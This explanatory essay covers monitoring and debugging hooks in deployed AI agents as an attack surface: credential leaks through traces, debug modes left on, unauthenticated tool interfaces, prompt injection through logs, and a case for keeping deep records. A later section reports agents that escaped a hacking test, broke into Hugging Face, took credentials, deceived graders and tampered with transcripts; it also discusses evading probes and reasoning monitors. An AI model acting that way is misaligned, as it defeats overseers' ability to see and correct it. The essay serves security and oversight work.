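# Oversight and debugging hooks in deployed AI systems as an attack surface

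## What monitoring and debugging hooks are and how attackers use them

A monitoring or debugging hook is a built-in way to watch, test or change a software system while it runs. Developers build many into AI systems, including logs, hidden instructions, debug modes, administrator consoles, controls that adjust a model's behaviour and switches that stop it. Anyone who reaches a hook can use it, including people the developer never meant to have access. Each hook therefore adds to the system's attack surface, which is all the points where an outsider can read from, write to or disrupt the system. The glossary of Agentic Threat Modeling, a guide to finding security weaknesses in AI agents, gives model inputs, tool interfaces and the channels between agents as examples. Its definition plainly covers logs and traces too, though the entry does not list them.

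AI agents, which are language models connected to tools so that they can act as well as answer, need closer monitoring than ordinary software. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for keeping agents running, describes an agent that reschedules medical appointments. A patient asks it to keep the old slot until the clinic confirms a new one, but the agent cancels the old slot first and then fails to find another. Every tool call succeeded, so a conventional log of status codes would show nothing wrong. To find the mistake, an engineer has to read what the patient asked for and the order in which the agent acted. Records of agents therefore tend to include the content of conversations and tool calls. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) goes as far as to say that an agent without inspectable traces "cannot be debugged, audited, or improved". The same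 content gives attackers a reason to steal the records.

### The parts of a deployed system

In an invented example, an online shop has put an AI agent in charge of refunds. A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for her £39 back. The agent looks up the order, pays the refund and sends a reply.

The model at the centre of the system is a trained network that turns text into more text. It writes in tokens, fragments about the length of a short word, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Engineers can read those probabilities to see where the model was uncertain. They can also read its raw reasoning, the text it writes while working towards an answer, before any summary or filtering. A shop that rents its model gets only as much of this data as the provider chooses to return. A shop that runs an open model on its own machines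 can also record the network's internal activity, which Wang, Pei and colleagues recommend for catching faults that start inside the model. Engineers with that access can also alter the activity. This is one form of steering, which means changing a model's behaviour at run time by editing its instructions or its internal activity.

The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions to the model, and users usually don't see it. The shop's prompt sets out the refund policy and lets the agent pay up to £100 without asking staff. Developers and support managers edit it when the policy changes.

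The scaffold is the software around the model that makes it an agent by giving it instructions, tools, memory and permissions. Most of the recording happens in the scaffold. Developers also add debug modes there, which let them run the agent one step at a time or inspect its memory, and checkpoints, which are saved states they can restore after a fault.

The tools are the programs the agent can call. The shop has one that searches orders and one that pays refunds through a payment company. Many systems connect the agent to its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools and data. Tools write their own debugging messages for the engineers who maintain them. The refund tool also needs a credential (a password, key or token that gives whoever holds it access to a system), which in this case is the shop's payment key.

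Requests to the model and the tools pass through a gateway, a server where the operations team tracks costs, sets limits and blocks traffic. The gateway is also a convenient place to record that traffic. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, distinguishes recorders inside the agent's software from recorders at a boundary such as a gateway. A boundary recorder needs no change to the agent, but it captures only what crosses the boundary.

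The records go to a log store, which engineers search after a complaint and auditors search once a year. They are often also sent to an observability platform, which is a service that collects, stores and displays traces, often run by an outside company. A trace is the step-by-step record of one agent run, with its prompts, reasoning, tool calls and results. LangSmith and Langfuse are two well-known platforms. According to *AgentLoupe* (2026), both record prompts, responses and the tool calls that the agent's framework declares, but miss what happens outside the framework, such as a program that the agent scheduled to run later.

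The last part is the admin console, the web page where the shop's staff read past runs, change settings and switch the agent off. The off switch is a stop control, a way to halt a model or agent while it is working. Another kind of stop control is a circuit breaker, which halts the agent automatically when some condition holds, such as too many errors in a row.

### The trace of one refund

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) proposes a format that sorts agent records into three kinds. Cognitive records hold prompts, the model's answers and any reasoning it exposes. Operational records hold the agent's own function calls, with their timing and outcome. Contextual records hold the agent's interactions with the outside world, including tool calls, database queries and web requests.

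When the agent starts, AgentTrace replaces each of the agent's public functions with a wrapper that takes the same inputs. The wrapper writes a "start" record and runs the original function. If the output contains a marked stretch of reasoning, the wrapper removes it and saves it as a cognitive record. The wrapper then writes a "complete" record with the duration and returns the remaining output. If the function fails, the wrapper writes an "error" record instead. To create contextual records, AgentTrace patches the standard libraries that programs use to reach databases and websites.

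Every record carries an identifier of its own, its kind, a time, a trace ID that ties it to the run and a span ID that ties it to one step. The rest varies. With fields chosen from those that OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists (OpenTelemetry is an open standard for this sort of data) and from AgentTrace, the kettle refund might leave this:

| Kind of record | Field | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | System instructions | The refund policy, with the £100 limit |
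| Cognitive | Input message | The customer's name, order number and complaint |
| Operational | Function, status, duration | Handle refund; complete; 6.4 seconds |
| Contextual | Database query and result | One order: kettle, £39, delivered nine days ago, home address |
| Cognitive | Raw reasoning | The claim is recent and under the limit, so staff need not approve it |
| Contextual | Tool name and call ID | Pay refund, with a number for this call |
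| Contextual | Tool arguments | Order number, £39, the shop's payment key in full |
| Contextual | Tool result | Refund accepted, with the payment company's reference |
| Cognitive | Output message | The reply to the customer |
| Cognitive | Token counts | 1,900 in; 260 out, of which 170 for reasoning |

The shop stores the payment key without meaning to. The scaffold adds the key to the arguments just before the tool runs, so the model never receives it, but the recorder copies the arguments a moment later. Taking the key out of the arguments might not keep it out of the records, because AgentTrace's contextual records include the headers of outgoing web requests, where many online services expect a key. Redaction at capture, which means removing secrets from a record before software first writes it, would help. If the shop cleans its records only after storing them, the key stays in the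 log store until then, and in every copy made in the meantime.

The kettle trace is detailed, but it lacks permission information, which covers what a system allowed the agent to do and within what limits. Wang, Sun and colleagues treat this information as a separate category and do not accept the agent's identity as a substitute. An auditor reading the trace would find the key used to move the money but no record of whether the agent had the right to use it.

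How much of this a real shop would store depends heavily on its software's defaults. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* marks tool arguments and results as possibly sensitive and makes both opt-in. Under these conventions, developers should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default. Those who need the content in production can keep it in a separate store with its own access rules and put only a reference in the trace.

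Commercial products often record content by default. Sentry's *Data Privacy* documentation says the observability platform's agent integrations collect prompts, system instructions, responses, tool arguments and tool results unless the customer turns this off. OpenAI's *Integrations and observability* says tracing is also on by default in the company's software kit for building agents, and that a default trace usually includes tool calls and their outputs. OpenAI's *Tracing module* lists fields for each tool call's name, input and output. In the kit's public code on GitHub, the setting that includes potentially sensitive inputs and outputs in traces originally defaulted to "true".

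Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), log messages must not contain credentials or secrets. But this rule applies to messages that a tool server sends over the protocol, and MCP has deprecated that channel as of version 2026-07-28 in favor of local error output or OpenTelemetry.

Model providers offer a zero data retention setting, under which they do not store prompts and outputs after answering. This setting would not have affected the kettle trace, because the shop's own software wrote it.

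### Reading and writing

Logs, traces, raw reasoning and token probabilities are read hooks, which let someone see what the system is doing. Debug commands, prompt edits, steering and stop controls are write hooks, which change what it does. In the shop, an analyst who studies last month's traces uses a read hook, and a manager who lowers the refund limit to £50 uses a write hook. An intruder with read access gets whatever the records contain, while one with write access gains some of the agent's powers, which here include paying out money.

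The division between read and write hooks is not clean. A thief who finds the payment key by reading a trace can then move money without going near the agent. AgentTrace's recording wrapper edits the model's answer before passing it to the rest of the program, so anyone who could alter the wrapper could alter the answer. Wang, Pei and colleagues find that most observability platforms also include functions such as prompt optimisation and deployment management, so a login that a company issued for viewing traces may also give access to write hooks.

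Developers still have good reason to want write hooks. Wang, Pei and colleagues gave an agent 32 tasks, including order processing, and ran each three times. In 72 of the 96 runs they planted an error, such as choosing the wrong order. When repair began only after a failed run had ended, 99% of runs reached the correct final state, but half of all runs had already done something unsafe, such as updating the wrong order, that a later correction could not undo. A monitor that could interrupt the agent mid-run raised the share of safe runs from 50% to 87.5%. It caught all 72 planted errors without a false alarm, though monitors in ordinary use should not be expected to do this well. The benefit of stopping early still seems real, and it depends on a working stop control.

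### Four ways a hook fails

A hook can expose data to someone who should not have it. An intruder on the shop's observability platform can read the customer's home address, the £100 limit and the payment key in a single trace. The key works until the shop replaces it.

Debugging code can disclose secrets even when no one has broken into the system. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code for agents. They found credential leaks or malicious code in 520 of them, about 3%. Debug logging accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 flaws that came from carelessness. A programmer prints a key to the screen while testing and forgets to remove the line. In ordinary software the key might appear only in a terminal window, but agent frameworks feed printed output into the model's context,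 the text it works from, so a user can get the key by asking for it.

A hook can also give an attacker control if it accepts commands from outsiders that the developer meant only for staff. If the shop leaves a debug command open to the internet, a stranger can raise the refund limit from £100 to £10,000. The agent then pays large refunds as normal, and each one looks routine in the trace. In the worst case, the flaw allows remote code execution, which lets an outsider run programs on someone else's machine. The attacker is then no longer limited to what the agent can do.

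Attackers can also write some of the text that people and programs read through hooks, because logs and traces copy what users type. A dishonest customer could word a complaint to look like the shop's own note that staff have approved the refund, so that the employee who reviews the trace believes it. If the shop has a second AI agent reading the logs for faults, the complaint could instead carry a prompt injection, which is text from an outsider that a model treats as instructions. *LogJack* (2026) points out that this takes little access, since applications typically log any user input that causes an error.

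The remaining failure is a halt, in which an outsider uses a hook to stop the service. An attacker who gets into the admin console could switch off the refund agent on the busiest day of the year, leaving customers waiting for their money. An attacker without console access might send a flood of faulty requests to trip a circuit breaker that halts the agent after repeated errors.

In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, Huang (2025) reached a similar list by dividing an agent system into seven layers and asking what could go wrong in each. The threats to the evaluation and observability layer include data leaking through logs and dashboards, malicious code in monitoring tools, false data fed to the monitors, and denial of service. Huang's denial of service, however, targets the testing of the agent, so the defenders can't see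 what the agent does while it keeps running. This might be worse than an outage for a shop whose agent can pay out money.

People who accept all these dangers still disagree about the remedy. Some would remove debugging access from a system before it reaches users, so that outsiders cannot use it. Others want developers to record more, because without records nobody can detect an attack or work out afterwards what it did. Others would publish system prompts and similar material, so that a leak reveals nothing new. Still others would limit a vendor's control over a system after selling it, so that neither the vendor nor someone who steals the vendor's access can take the system over. The four positions can be combined. The shop could remove its debug commands, keep fuller records without the payment key, publish its refund instructions and refuse its software supplier a permanent login.

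## The case for removing debugging access from deployed systems

Engineers who favor removing debugging access before release argue that an attacker cannot use code that is not there. If the refund agent's developers delete the command that changes the refund limit before the agent is deployed, no stolen password or careless setting can bring it back. This is part of an approach called secure by default, in which software arrives with risky features absent or switched off and customers turn on what they need. Debugging code is a particular concern because programmers often write it to get around a check. For instance, someone testing a broken login page wants a way in that does not depend on that page.

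### The sendmail debug option

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a self-copying program called the Morris worm began to spread across the internet. Spafford (1989) recounts in *The Internet Worm* that it reached thousands of machines and infected some so many times that they could do no other work. It got in partly through sendmail, the program that routed mail on most computers running Berkeley's version of Unix.

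Sendmail had a debug option that let testers at other sites run programs through it, which sendmail did not allow for ordinary incoming mail. Testers could use it to check that mail was arriving and see the state of the mail system without logging in. The Morris worm used it to run its own code. According to Spafford, people often used the option because sendmail was hard to configure, and many vendors and site administrators left it on.

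*Sendmail Debug Mode*, part of an analysis from MIT, reports that several people had told Berkeley during the 4.2BSD release that sendmail's debug option was on by default. The option was still on in the later 4.3BSD and in Sun's versions.

Ultrix, another version of Unix, suggests what removal could achieve. Its makers had debug mode on in a test version of their newest release but turned it off before shipping. The worm also exploited a programming error in the finger service, which gave outsiders information about a machine's users. Ultrix escaped that attack too, because its production releases did not include the service. The faulty routine was also a leftover, kept for compatibility with old programs, and nobody should have needed it after 1979.

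Removing sendmail's debug option would not have stopped the worm everywhere, because the worm also guessed passwords and used logins that required no password. Repairing sendmail therefore helped only in combination with other fixes.

### Active debug code as a class of weakness

*CWE-489*, now titled "Active Debug Code", has been in the nonprofit MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses since 2006. It covers any product that reaches customers with its debugging code still working. Programmers commonly add a "back door" for testing and don't intend to ship it. Because the back door isn't part of the product's design, nobody examines how an attacker could use it. At the least, an attacker learns how the application works. At worst, the attacker gains full control of the application and its server, an outcome MITRE considers common. The only remedy the entry gives is to remove the code before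 deployment. It rates automated scanning of source code as highly effective for finding the problem, though a scan catches only some instances.

GCVE's *CWE-489*, a public listing of vulnerabilities in this class, contains 175. They range from a tool's leftover development code that could delete a computer's manual pages, which the maintainer calls a major annoyance with no malicious potential, to a critical flaw in a router that shipped with a fixed administrator password. The count is probably too low, because people who file vulnerabilities often choose a different class. For example, the official records for the two debugging flaws in AI software described below, in MCP Inspector and SmythOS, classify both as authentication failures.

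One case in the listing suggests that switching debugging code off may not be enough. A May 2026 advisory reports that Algernon, a small web server, automatically turned on debug mode whenever someone started it with a single file. After an error, it could then send any visitor the full source of a script, including any passwords in it. For several file types, debug mode stayed on even when an administrator chose the production setting. If the production version had contained no debug page, debug mode could not have exposed scripts this way.

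### Debugging left on in AI systems

*We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, by Rehme, Piontek and Marx of the security consultancy SRLabs, describes the plainest AI case, from 2026. A large, unnamed company had put an assistant on the public internet. The assistant's server ran Django, a popular framework for building websites, with debug mode on. In this mode, Django responds to a server error with a page showing the failing code and the program's settings. The researchers got the system prompt and the administrator's username and password from this page without logging in or attacking the model.

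They used the password to enter the admin console, where they could read every conversation and change how the assistant behaved. The console also displayed working login tokens for the company's identity system, one of which gave access to the employee directory, with its millions of accounts. The company has since fixed the problems. The problems have no severity score because the fault was in one company's settings rather than in Django.

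Turning debug mode off would have closed this path, but an attacker might still have got into the console by guessing the administrator's password. Rehme and colleagues say they could have found it on a list of the most common passwords. The console also had no second login step and no limit on attempts.

SmythOS, a system for building and running agents, had a flaw in versions up to 0.0.15 that let a remote caller bypass authentication by adding certain debugging headers (labels attached to a web request). The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published the official record, *CVE-2026-7022 Detail* (2026), on 26 April 2026. According to *CVE-2026-7022* by the security company SentinelOne, the developers apparently meant these headers for development or testing but left them reachable in production.

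Published severity scores for the flaw differ. The record lists 6.9 out of 10 (medium) under version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). *CVE-2026-7022* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), lists 5.5 under the same version and 7.3 (high) under the previous one.

It is also unclear whether a fix exists. The vendor did not respond to the person who reported the flaw, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-7022* (2026) lists no fix or workaround. But Mend.io's *CVE-2026-7022* (2026) marks the package as affected from version 1.5.0 up to but not including 1.8.1, which suggests that 1.8.1 fixed the flaw. Neither version number is easy to reconcile with the official record's 0.0.15. A company that runs SmythOS could avoid relying on these records by discarding requests with debugging headers at its gateway, which in effect removes the hook.

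### Claude Code's source map

A debugging aid can also do harm without giving anyone access to a running system. On 31 March 2026, users noticed that version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, included a source map, a file developers use to trace a product's compact code back to the original code. It exposed nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines of code, according to the security news site The Hacker News (2026).

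Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, reported that the leaked files contained the agent's scaffold but not the model's weights. Anthropic said the leak involved no sensitive customer data or credentials, and blamed human error in packaging the release. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025.

The damage seems to have been mostly indirect. People copied one public repository of the code more than 82,000 times. Criminals then offered what looked like the leaked code and used it to install data-stealing malware. Security specialists also warned that attackers could now study how the agent handles data and plan around its safeguards, but they were not reporting an actual attack.

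The remedy in this case is to remove the source map before release, because a login cannot protect a file that is already public. Anthropic would have lost little by doing so, since its engineers could have kept the source map for their own use. The difficulty is remembering to remove it every time. According to ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, blamed a manual step in the release process and said the team had since improved the automation.

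### The dispute over Comet

In November 2025 the browser security company SquareX accused Perplexity of building a dangerous interface into Comet, a browser with an AI agent. SquareX reported in *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands* that the interface let Comet's built-in extensions run commands on the user's computer without explicit permission. Comet had two such extensions, both hidden from the user. One carried out the agent's actions, and the other was a monitoring hook that collected browser data and tracked what the first extension did.

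Only pages on Perplexity's own site could communicate with the extensions, according to SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*. So an attacker would first have had to break into Perplexity's systems or hijack an extension, for example by intercepting network traffic. For their demonstration, SquareX's researchers installed an imitation of the monitoring extension by hand.

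Perplexity called this "fake security research". According to TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*, the company said that a user would have to turn on developer mode and install malware manually, and that Comet asks for consent before it runs local tools. SquareX answered that its researchers never saw a request for permission and that three outsiders had reproduced the attack. The companies also disagree about the original report, which Perplexity says arrived as a link to a document it could not open.

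Perplexity is right that the demonstration proves little, because someone who can persuade a user to install malware has many other options. SquareX's broader worry is more convincing, that an intruder who took over Perplexity's site might have been able to use the interface to get into every user's computer. Checking where a command came from would not help, since it would come from the approved site. Perplexity changed the browser as a precaution, and SquareX says the update disabled the interface. Perplexity knew of no attacks on its users.

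### Misplaced trust in local connections

A computer can offer a service to programs on the same machine through an address called localhost. Developers often don't require a password for such a service because they assume that anyone who can connect is already using the machine. But browsers run code from strangers' websites on that machine, and under some conditions this code can also reach the service.

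MCP Inspector, Anthropic's tool for testing and debugging MCP servers, consists of a web page for the developer and a helper program that starts the servers. NVD's *CVE-2025-49596 Detail* (2025), published on 13 June, describes remote code execution in versions below 0.14.1, which was possible because the helper did not check who was sending it commands. The flaw has a critical severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

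The instructions for MCP Inspector limited its use to trusted networks such as localhost. Lumelsky (2025), in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, showed that if a developer visited a hostile web page while the tool was running, the page could still use a 19-year-old browser flaw to send commands to the tool's helper program. Lumelsky's company, Oligo Security, also found copies of the tool exposed directly to the internet. Anthropic had first heard of the problem from another researcher on 26 March 2025. In version 0.14.1 it added a session token, a secret that a program must present before the helper accepts its commands, and an origin check, which refuses requests from web pages on unapproved sites.

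An AI agent with a browser can weaken the second of these protections. AutoGen Studio, a Microsoft research prototype for designing teams of agents, relied on an origin check that admitted only local pages. Microsoft (2026) reported on 18 June that its researchers had bypassed the check using a website-summarising agent on the same machine. When the agent opened a hostile page, the page's code started a program of the researchers' choosing under the developer's account, with no further action by the user.

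Three mistakes made this possible. The origin check accepted the page because the agent's browser was local. The software's login system skipped the connection on the assumption that another part of the program would check it, but that part never did, so turning on the login feature made a developer no safer. The program then ran whatever command it received. Microsoft does not fully explain the first mistake. A browser normally reports the site a page came from, so the check should have rejected a hostile page. The demonstration still suggests that the session token is the more dependable half of Anthropic's fix.

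Microsoft wrote that the flawed code had never appeared on PyPI, the public library of Python packages, but The Hacker News (2026) found it there in two pre-releases, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2. An ordinary installation fetches the stable version, 0.4.2.2, which does not contain the flawed code. Developers who built the software from its public source before the fix were also exposed. The maintainers fixed the source by putting the connection behind the normal login and no longer accepting commands from the web address, but in June the fix was not yet on PyPI. Neither account gives a severity score or reports any real attack.

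Trusting a connection because of the machine it comes from is a mistake much older than AI. In 1988 Berkeley Unix let users list machines whose logins needed no password, and the Morris worm used these lists to spread between computers. *Sendmail Debug Mode* points out that the system trusted the machine rather than the user, which left an account open to attack even when its owner was away. Spafford recommended removing the mechanism and possibly replacing it with something like Kerberos, a login system that issues temporary keys. The same assumption underlies the 2026 advisory on Algernon, which suggests showing debug pages only to local visitors and cites Django as a model. But in the SRLabs case, Django sent its debug page to strangers on the internet. A local-only rule also might not keep out a web page that an agent opened on the same machine.

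Other developers rely on a private network to keep strangers out. In a May 2026 survey of exposed AI applications, Microsoft found that 15% of remote MCP servers were severely insecure and gave access to sensitive internal data and functions without a login. Some gave access to personnel systems or private code. The figure may not hold elsewhere, because it comes from Microsoft's cloud security product and the company does not say how many servers it covers.

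The survey also describes Mage AI, a platform for building data and AI pipelines. Its standard installation on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, put a control page on the internet without a login. Anyone who found the page could run commands with almost complete control over those servers, and attackers did. Mage AI now requires a login by default. Two other products in the survey, AutoGen Studio and an agent framework named kagent, also come without a login but stay off the public internet unless someone puts them there, so their safety depends on every later administrator knowing that they have no login.

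### Where removal would have worked

The table gives a judgement on each case. "Authentication" here means a working check on who is using the hook.

| Case | CVSS score | Fix | Would removal have prevented it? | Would authentication have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sendmail debug option, 1988 | None | Patch to sendmail | Yes, for this route | Partly; the worm also guessed passwords |
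| MCP Inspector, June 2025 | 9.4 | Session token and origin check | Only by giving up the tool | Yes |
| Comet, November 2025 (disputed) | None given | Update that disabled the interface, according to SquareX | Yes | Not if the attacker controlled Perplexity's site |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | None given | More automation in the release process | Yes | No |
| SmythOS, April 2026 | 6.9 | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
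| Mage AI, reported May 2026 | None given | Login on by default | Only by giving up the command page | Yes |
| AutoGen Studio, June 2026 | None given | Normal login; no commands from the web address | Only by giving up the MCP connection | Yes |
| SRLabs assistant, 2026 | None | Company corrected its settings | Yes for the debug page; the weak password would have remained | Yes for the console, if it had a second login step |

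Removal works best for things that nobody outside the developer's team needs, such as a debug page or a source map. It works poorly for MCP Inspector, which has the highest score in the table, and for Mage AI, which attackers have exploited, because both products exist partly to run commands for their users. Removing that ability would take away most of their value, so their developers had to verify who was sending the commands.

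MCP Inspector and AutoGen Studio further complicate the case for removal because they are developer tools, not meant for production. A rule about cleaning up software before deployment does not cover a program on a developer's laptop, even though the laptop may hold credentials for the production system. Supporters of removal can fairly reply that people did put copies of both tools on the internet, where they did not belong. They can also point out that users of AutoGen Studio's stable version were safe from this attack because it lacked the vulnerable connection, which suggests that even developer tools should leave rarely needed features out of the standard installation. Microsoft also advises developers not to run AutoGen Studio on the same machine as an agent that browses untrusted pages.

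Removing debugging access makes faults harder to find. Rehme and colleagues call Django's debug page "invaluable" on a developer's laptop, but some faults appear only in production, when real customers make requests that no tester thought of. Some test hooks are also useful only if they work in production, such as the string Anthropic publishes so that developers can check how their software handles a refusal.

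A related fear is that engineers who lose an official hook will improvise a worse one. This seems plausible, but the evidence is thin. *Sendmail Debug Mode* repeats a rumour that sendmail's author added the debug feature to get around security on a machine he was using for testing. If that is true, this notorious 1980s debug hook was itself improvised by someone who lacked proper access. Chen and colleagues found that debug logging caused most of the careless credential flaws in agent skills, which shows how badly improvised debugging can leak, but not that anyone improvised because they had lost a better tool.

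Some evidence supports the other side. MIT's Project Athena, a campus computing project, had turned off sendmail's debug mode before the worm appeared, and the MIT analysts found that repairing sendmail did not interfere with normal users. But it is administrators who would miss debug mode, and the analysis does not report how they managed without it.

Removing debugging access hastily during an attack can be worse than either keeping it or removing it in advance. When administrators realised in 1988 that the worm was spreading through sendmail, many shut down their mail entirely. This delayed some critical messages by as much as twenty hours, including information about how to stop the worm, while the worm kept spreading by other routes. Similarly, an AI company that switched off all its logs after a trace leaked could no longer see what the intruder did next.

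The case for removing debug commands is much stronger than the case for removing records. An online shop can manage without a command that lets a caller skip the login. But if it keeps no record of what its agent did, it has no good way to answer a customer who says her £39 never arrived.

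## The case for recording what deployed systems do

The shop needs only a short record of the payment, with its time and result, to answer the customer whose £39 never arrived. Supporters of deeper records want the shop to keep prompts, tool calls and, where available, the model's raw reasoning. They argue that developers cannot predict everything a model might do wrong, and so cannot know which details will matter. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour that the company had seen in its models over the previous six months.

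Engineers can often reproduce a failure in an ordinary program by rerunning it with the same input. This is less reliable with an agent because, as *AgentLoupe* points out, the same request can lead to different actions each time. The model may also be unavailable by the time anyone investigates. In July 2026 OpenAI shut down a research model after it took part in a break-in. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that outside investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research could not query that model. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts.

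### Hugging Face's July 2026 intrusion

An intruder broke into part of the production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The intruder took credentials and moved between internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected this with a language model that sorts through security telemetry, the signals that servers and networks produce as they run. The combination of several signals revealed the intrusion.

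Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyze the log of the intruder's actions, which held more than 17,000 events. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys, all in hours instead of the usual days. The company had first tried commercial models, but they blocked the work because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender submitting attack commands from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company.

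Hugging Face took longer to detect the intrusion than to analyse it. On Thursday 16 July it wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", without giving an exact time. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's servers to early on Saturday 11 July, so the intruder probably went undetected all weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

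The intruder turned out to be a group of agents running on OpenAI's models. OpenAI had been measuring the models' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off, and the agents escaped the test environment to look for the answers. Hugging Face could see from its log what the agents had done, but on 16 July it still did not know which model was behind the attack. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

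OpenAI could say more about motive because it had kept the agents' raw reasoning. Its researchers searched the reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of past runs and found that cheating had become more common during the training runs that led to the incident. In one of those runs, the rate of unauthorized contact between agents stayed fairly steady, but serious cases, such as improper data sharing, rose sharply. OpenAI had stored this text before it knew what to look for, and could not have searched it if a monitor had checked each run once and then deleted the record.

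The companies also needed each other's records to realise they were investigating the same event. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its data was affected. Three days later OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation.

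None of this prevented the break-in, although OpenAI had several warnings. On 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised on a shared software server, and noticed some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the same kind of activity. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the server had failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired the server and resumed its hacking tests two days later.

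No monitor was reading the agents' reasoning during these tests. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since OpenAI found the models "highly explicit" in their reasoning about trying to deceive the graders. But the company responsible is making this claim in hindsight, and an earlier alert would have helped only if staff had taken it more seriously than the one on 27 June.

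The agents also tried to tamper with their transcripts. According to Henry, METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out better ones it had missed. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but none affected the logs its graders and monitors read. The two findings may concern different copies of the record, so they need not conflict.

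### Readable reasoning and its limits

OpenAI's search worked because its models reasoned mostly in language that people can follow. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should try to keep this raw reasoning, also called "chain of thought", readable. Its 41 authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The paper argues that a model can do only a limited amount of computation before each token, so on a hard enough task it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as most people need paper for long division. A harmful plan with many steps would then have to pass through text that a monitor can read. Models also tend to reason in writing when they don't need to, but this habit gives weaker protection because training could remove it.

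Korbak and colleagues accept that such a monitor will miss some misbehaviour, but they are more concerned that developers could lose readable reasoning by accident. If training rewards only correct answers, the reasoning may drift into a shorthand that people can't read. If training penalises reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to hide that reasoning while still misbehaving. Future models might also reason entirely in internal numbers. Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure how well a monitor can follow each model's reasoning, and to consider the result when they train and release models.

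There are now signs that models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) says that developers who want to base a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, on reading a model's reasoning would first have to show that the model cannot cause a catastrophe without written reasoning. This will be harder to show as models get better at solving problems silently.

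*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It distinguishes three ways that monitoring a model's reasoning can fail. The reasoning may omit what a monitor needs, it may be hard to understand, or it may be clear and the monitor may still draw the wrong conclusion. The first is the most serious, because a better monitor cannot help if the reasoning gives no information about the model's behaviour beyond what is in the prompt. The researchers trained models to keep their reasoning useful to monitors, and this worked even on models whose reasoning had already become less useful. They don't yet know whether the gains would persist after further training or in a model that tried to evade the monitor.

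Developers have also started to read models' internal activity. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that monitors the company's internal use of its models. The first layer consists of activation probes, small detectors that look for signs of a particular concept in the network's activity. The later layers are, in order, a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and human responders. OpenAI tests the system partly on recorded incidents, which gives it another reason to keep those records. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now bases monitors in production on tools that translate internal activity into text, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

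Henry gives an example of what access to a model's internals can add. Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 4.5 through 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving. It never misbehaved, but in more than 80 scenarios it said it suspected a test. Researchers then steered its internal activity away from this suspicion. Misbehaviour rose to 8 or 9% with some settings, though it stayed between 0 and 5% with most. The original test had therefore made the model look somewhat safer than it was.

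Probes are a new secret for a company to protect. Henry cites work by Bailey and colleagues, who reduced a probe's detection rate to zero when they had access to the probe or control over the model's training. An attacker who stole a company's probes could practise evading them in private.

A company that rents access to a model can't do most of this. Providers often withhold even the model's raw reasoning from customers, partly to stop competitors from copying their models. The company has to rely on the provider's monitors and its own record of what the agent did.

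### Three months of missing audit logs

A company may also believe it is keeping records when it isn't. OpenAI gives customers of its API platform an audit log, which lists administrative changes to their account, such as new users and new API keys. In November 2025, OpenAI split one large service into several smaller ones. According to OpenAI, one of the new services had the wrong setting for publishing audit events. The service kept handling customers' changes, but the records of those changes were lost.

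Nobody at OpenAI noticed the missing audit events for about three months. A separate fault in the same publishing path had disrupted the monitoring that might have caught the problem, and OpenAI had no alert for a drop in audit events. Without one, such a gap is easy to overlook, because the log looks much like one from a quiet week. Customers reported the gap on 19 February 2026, and engineers then corrected the setting in two hours and 17 minutes.

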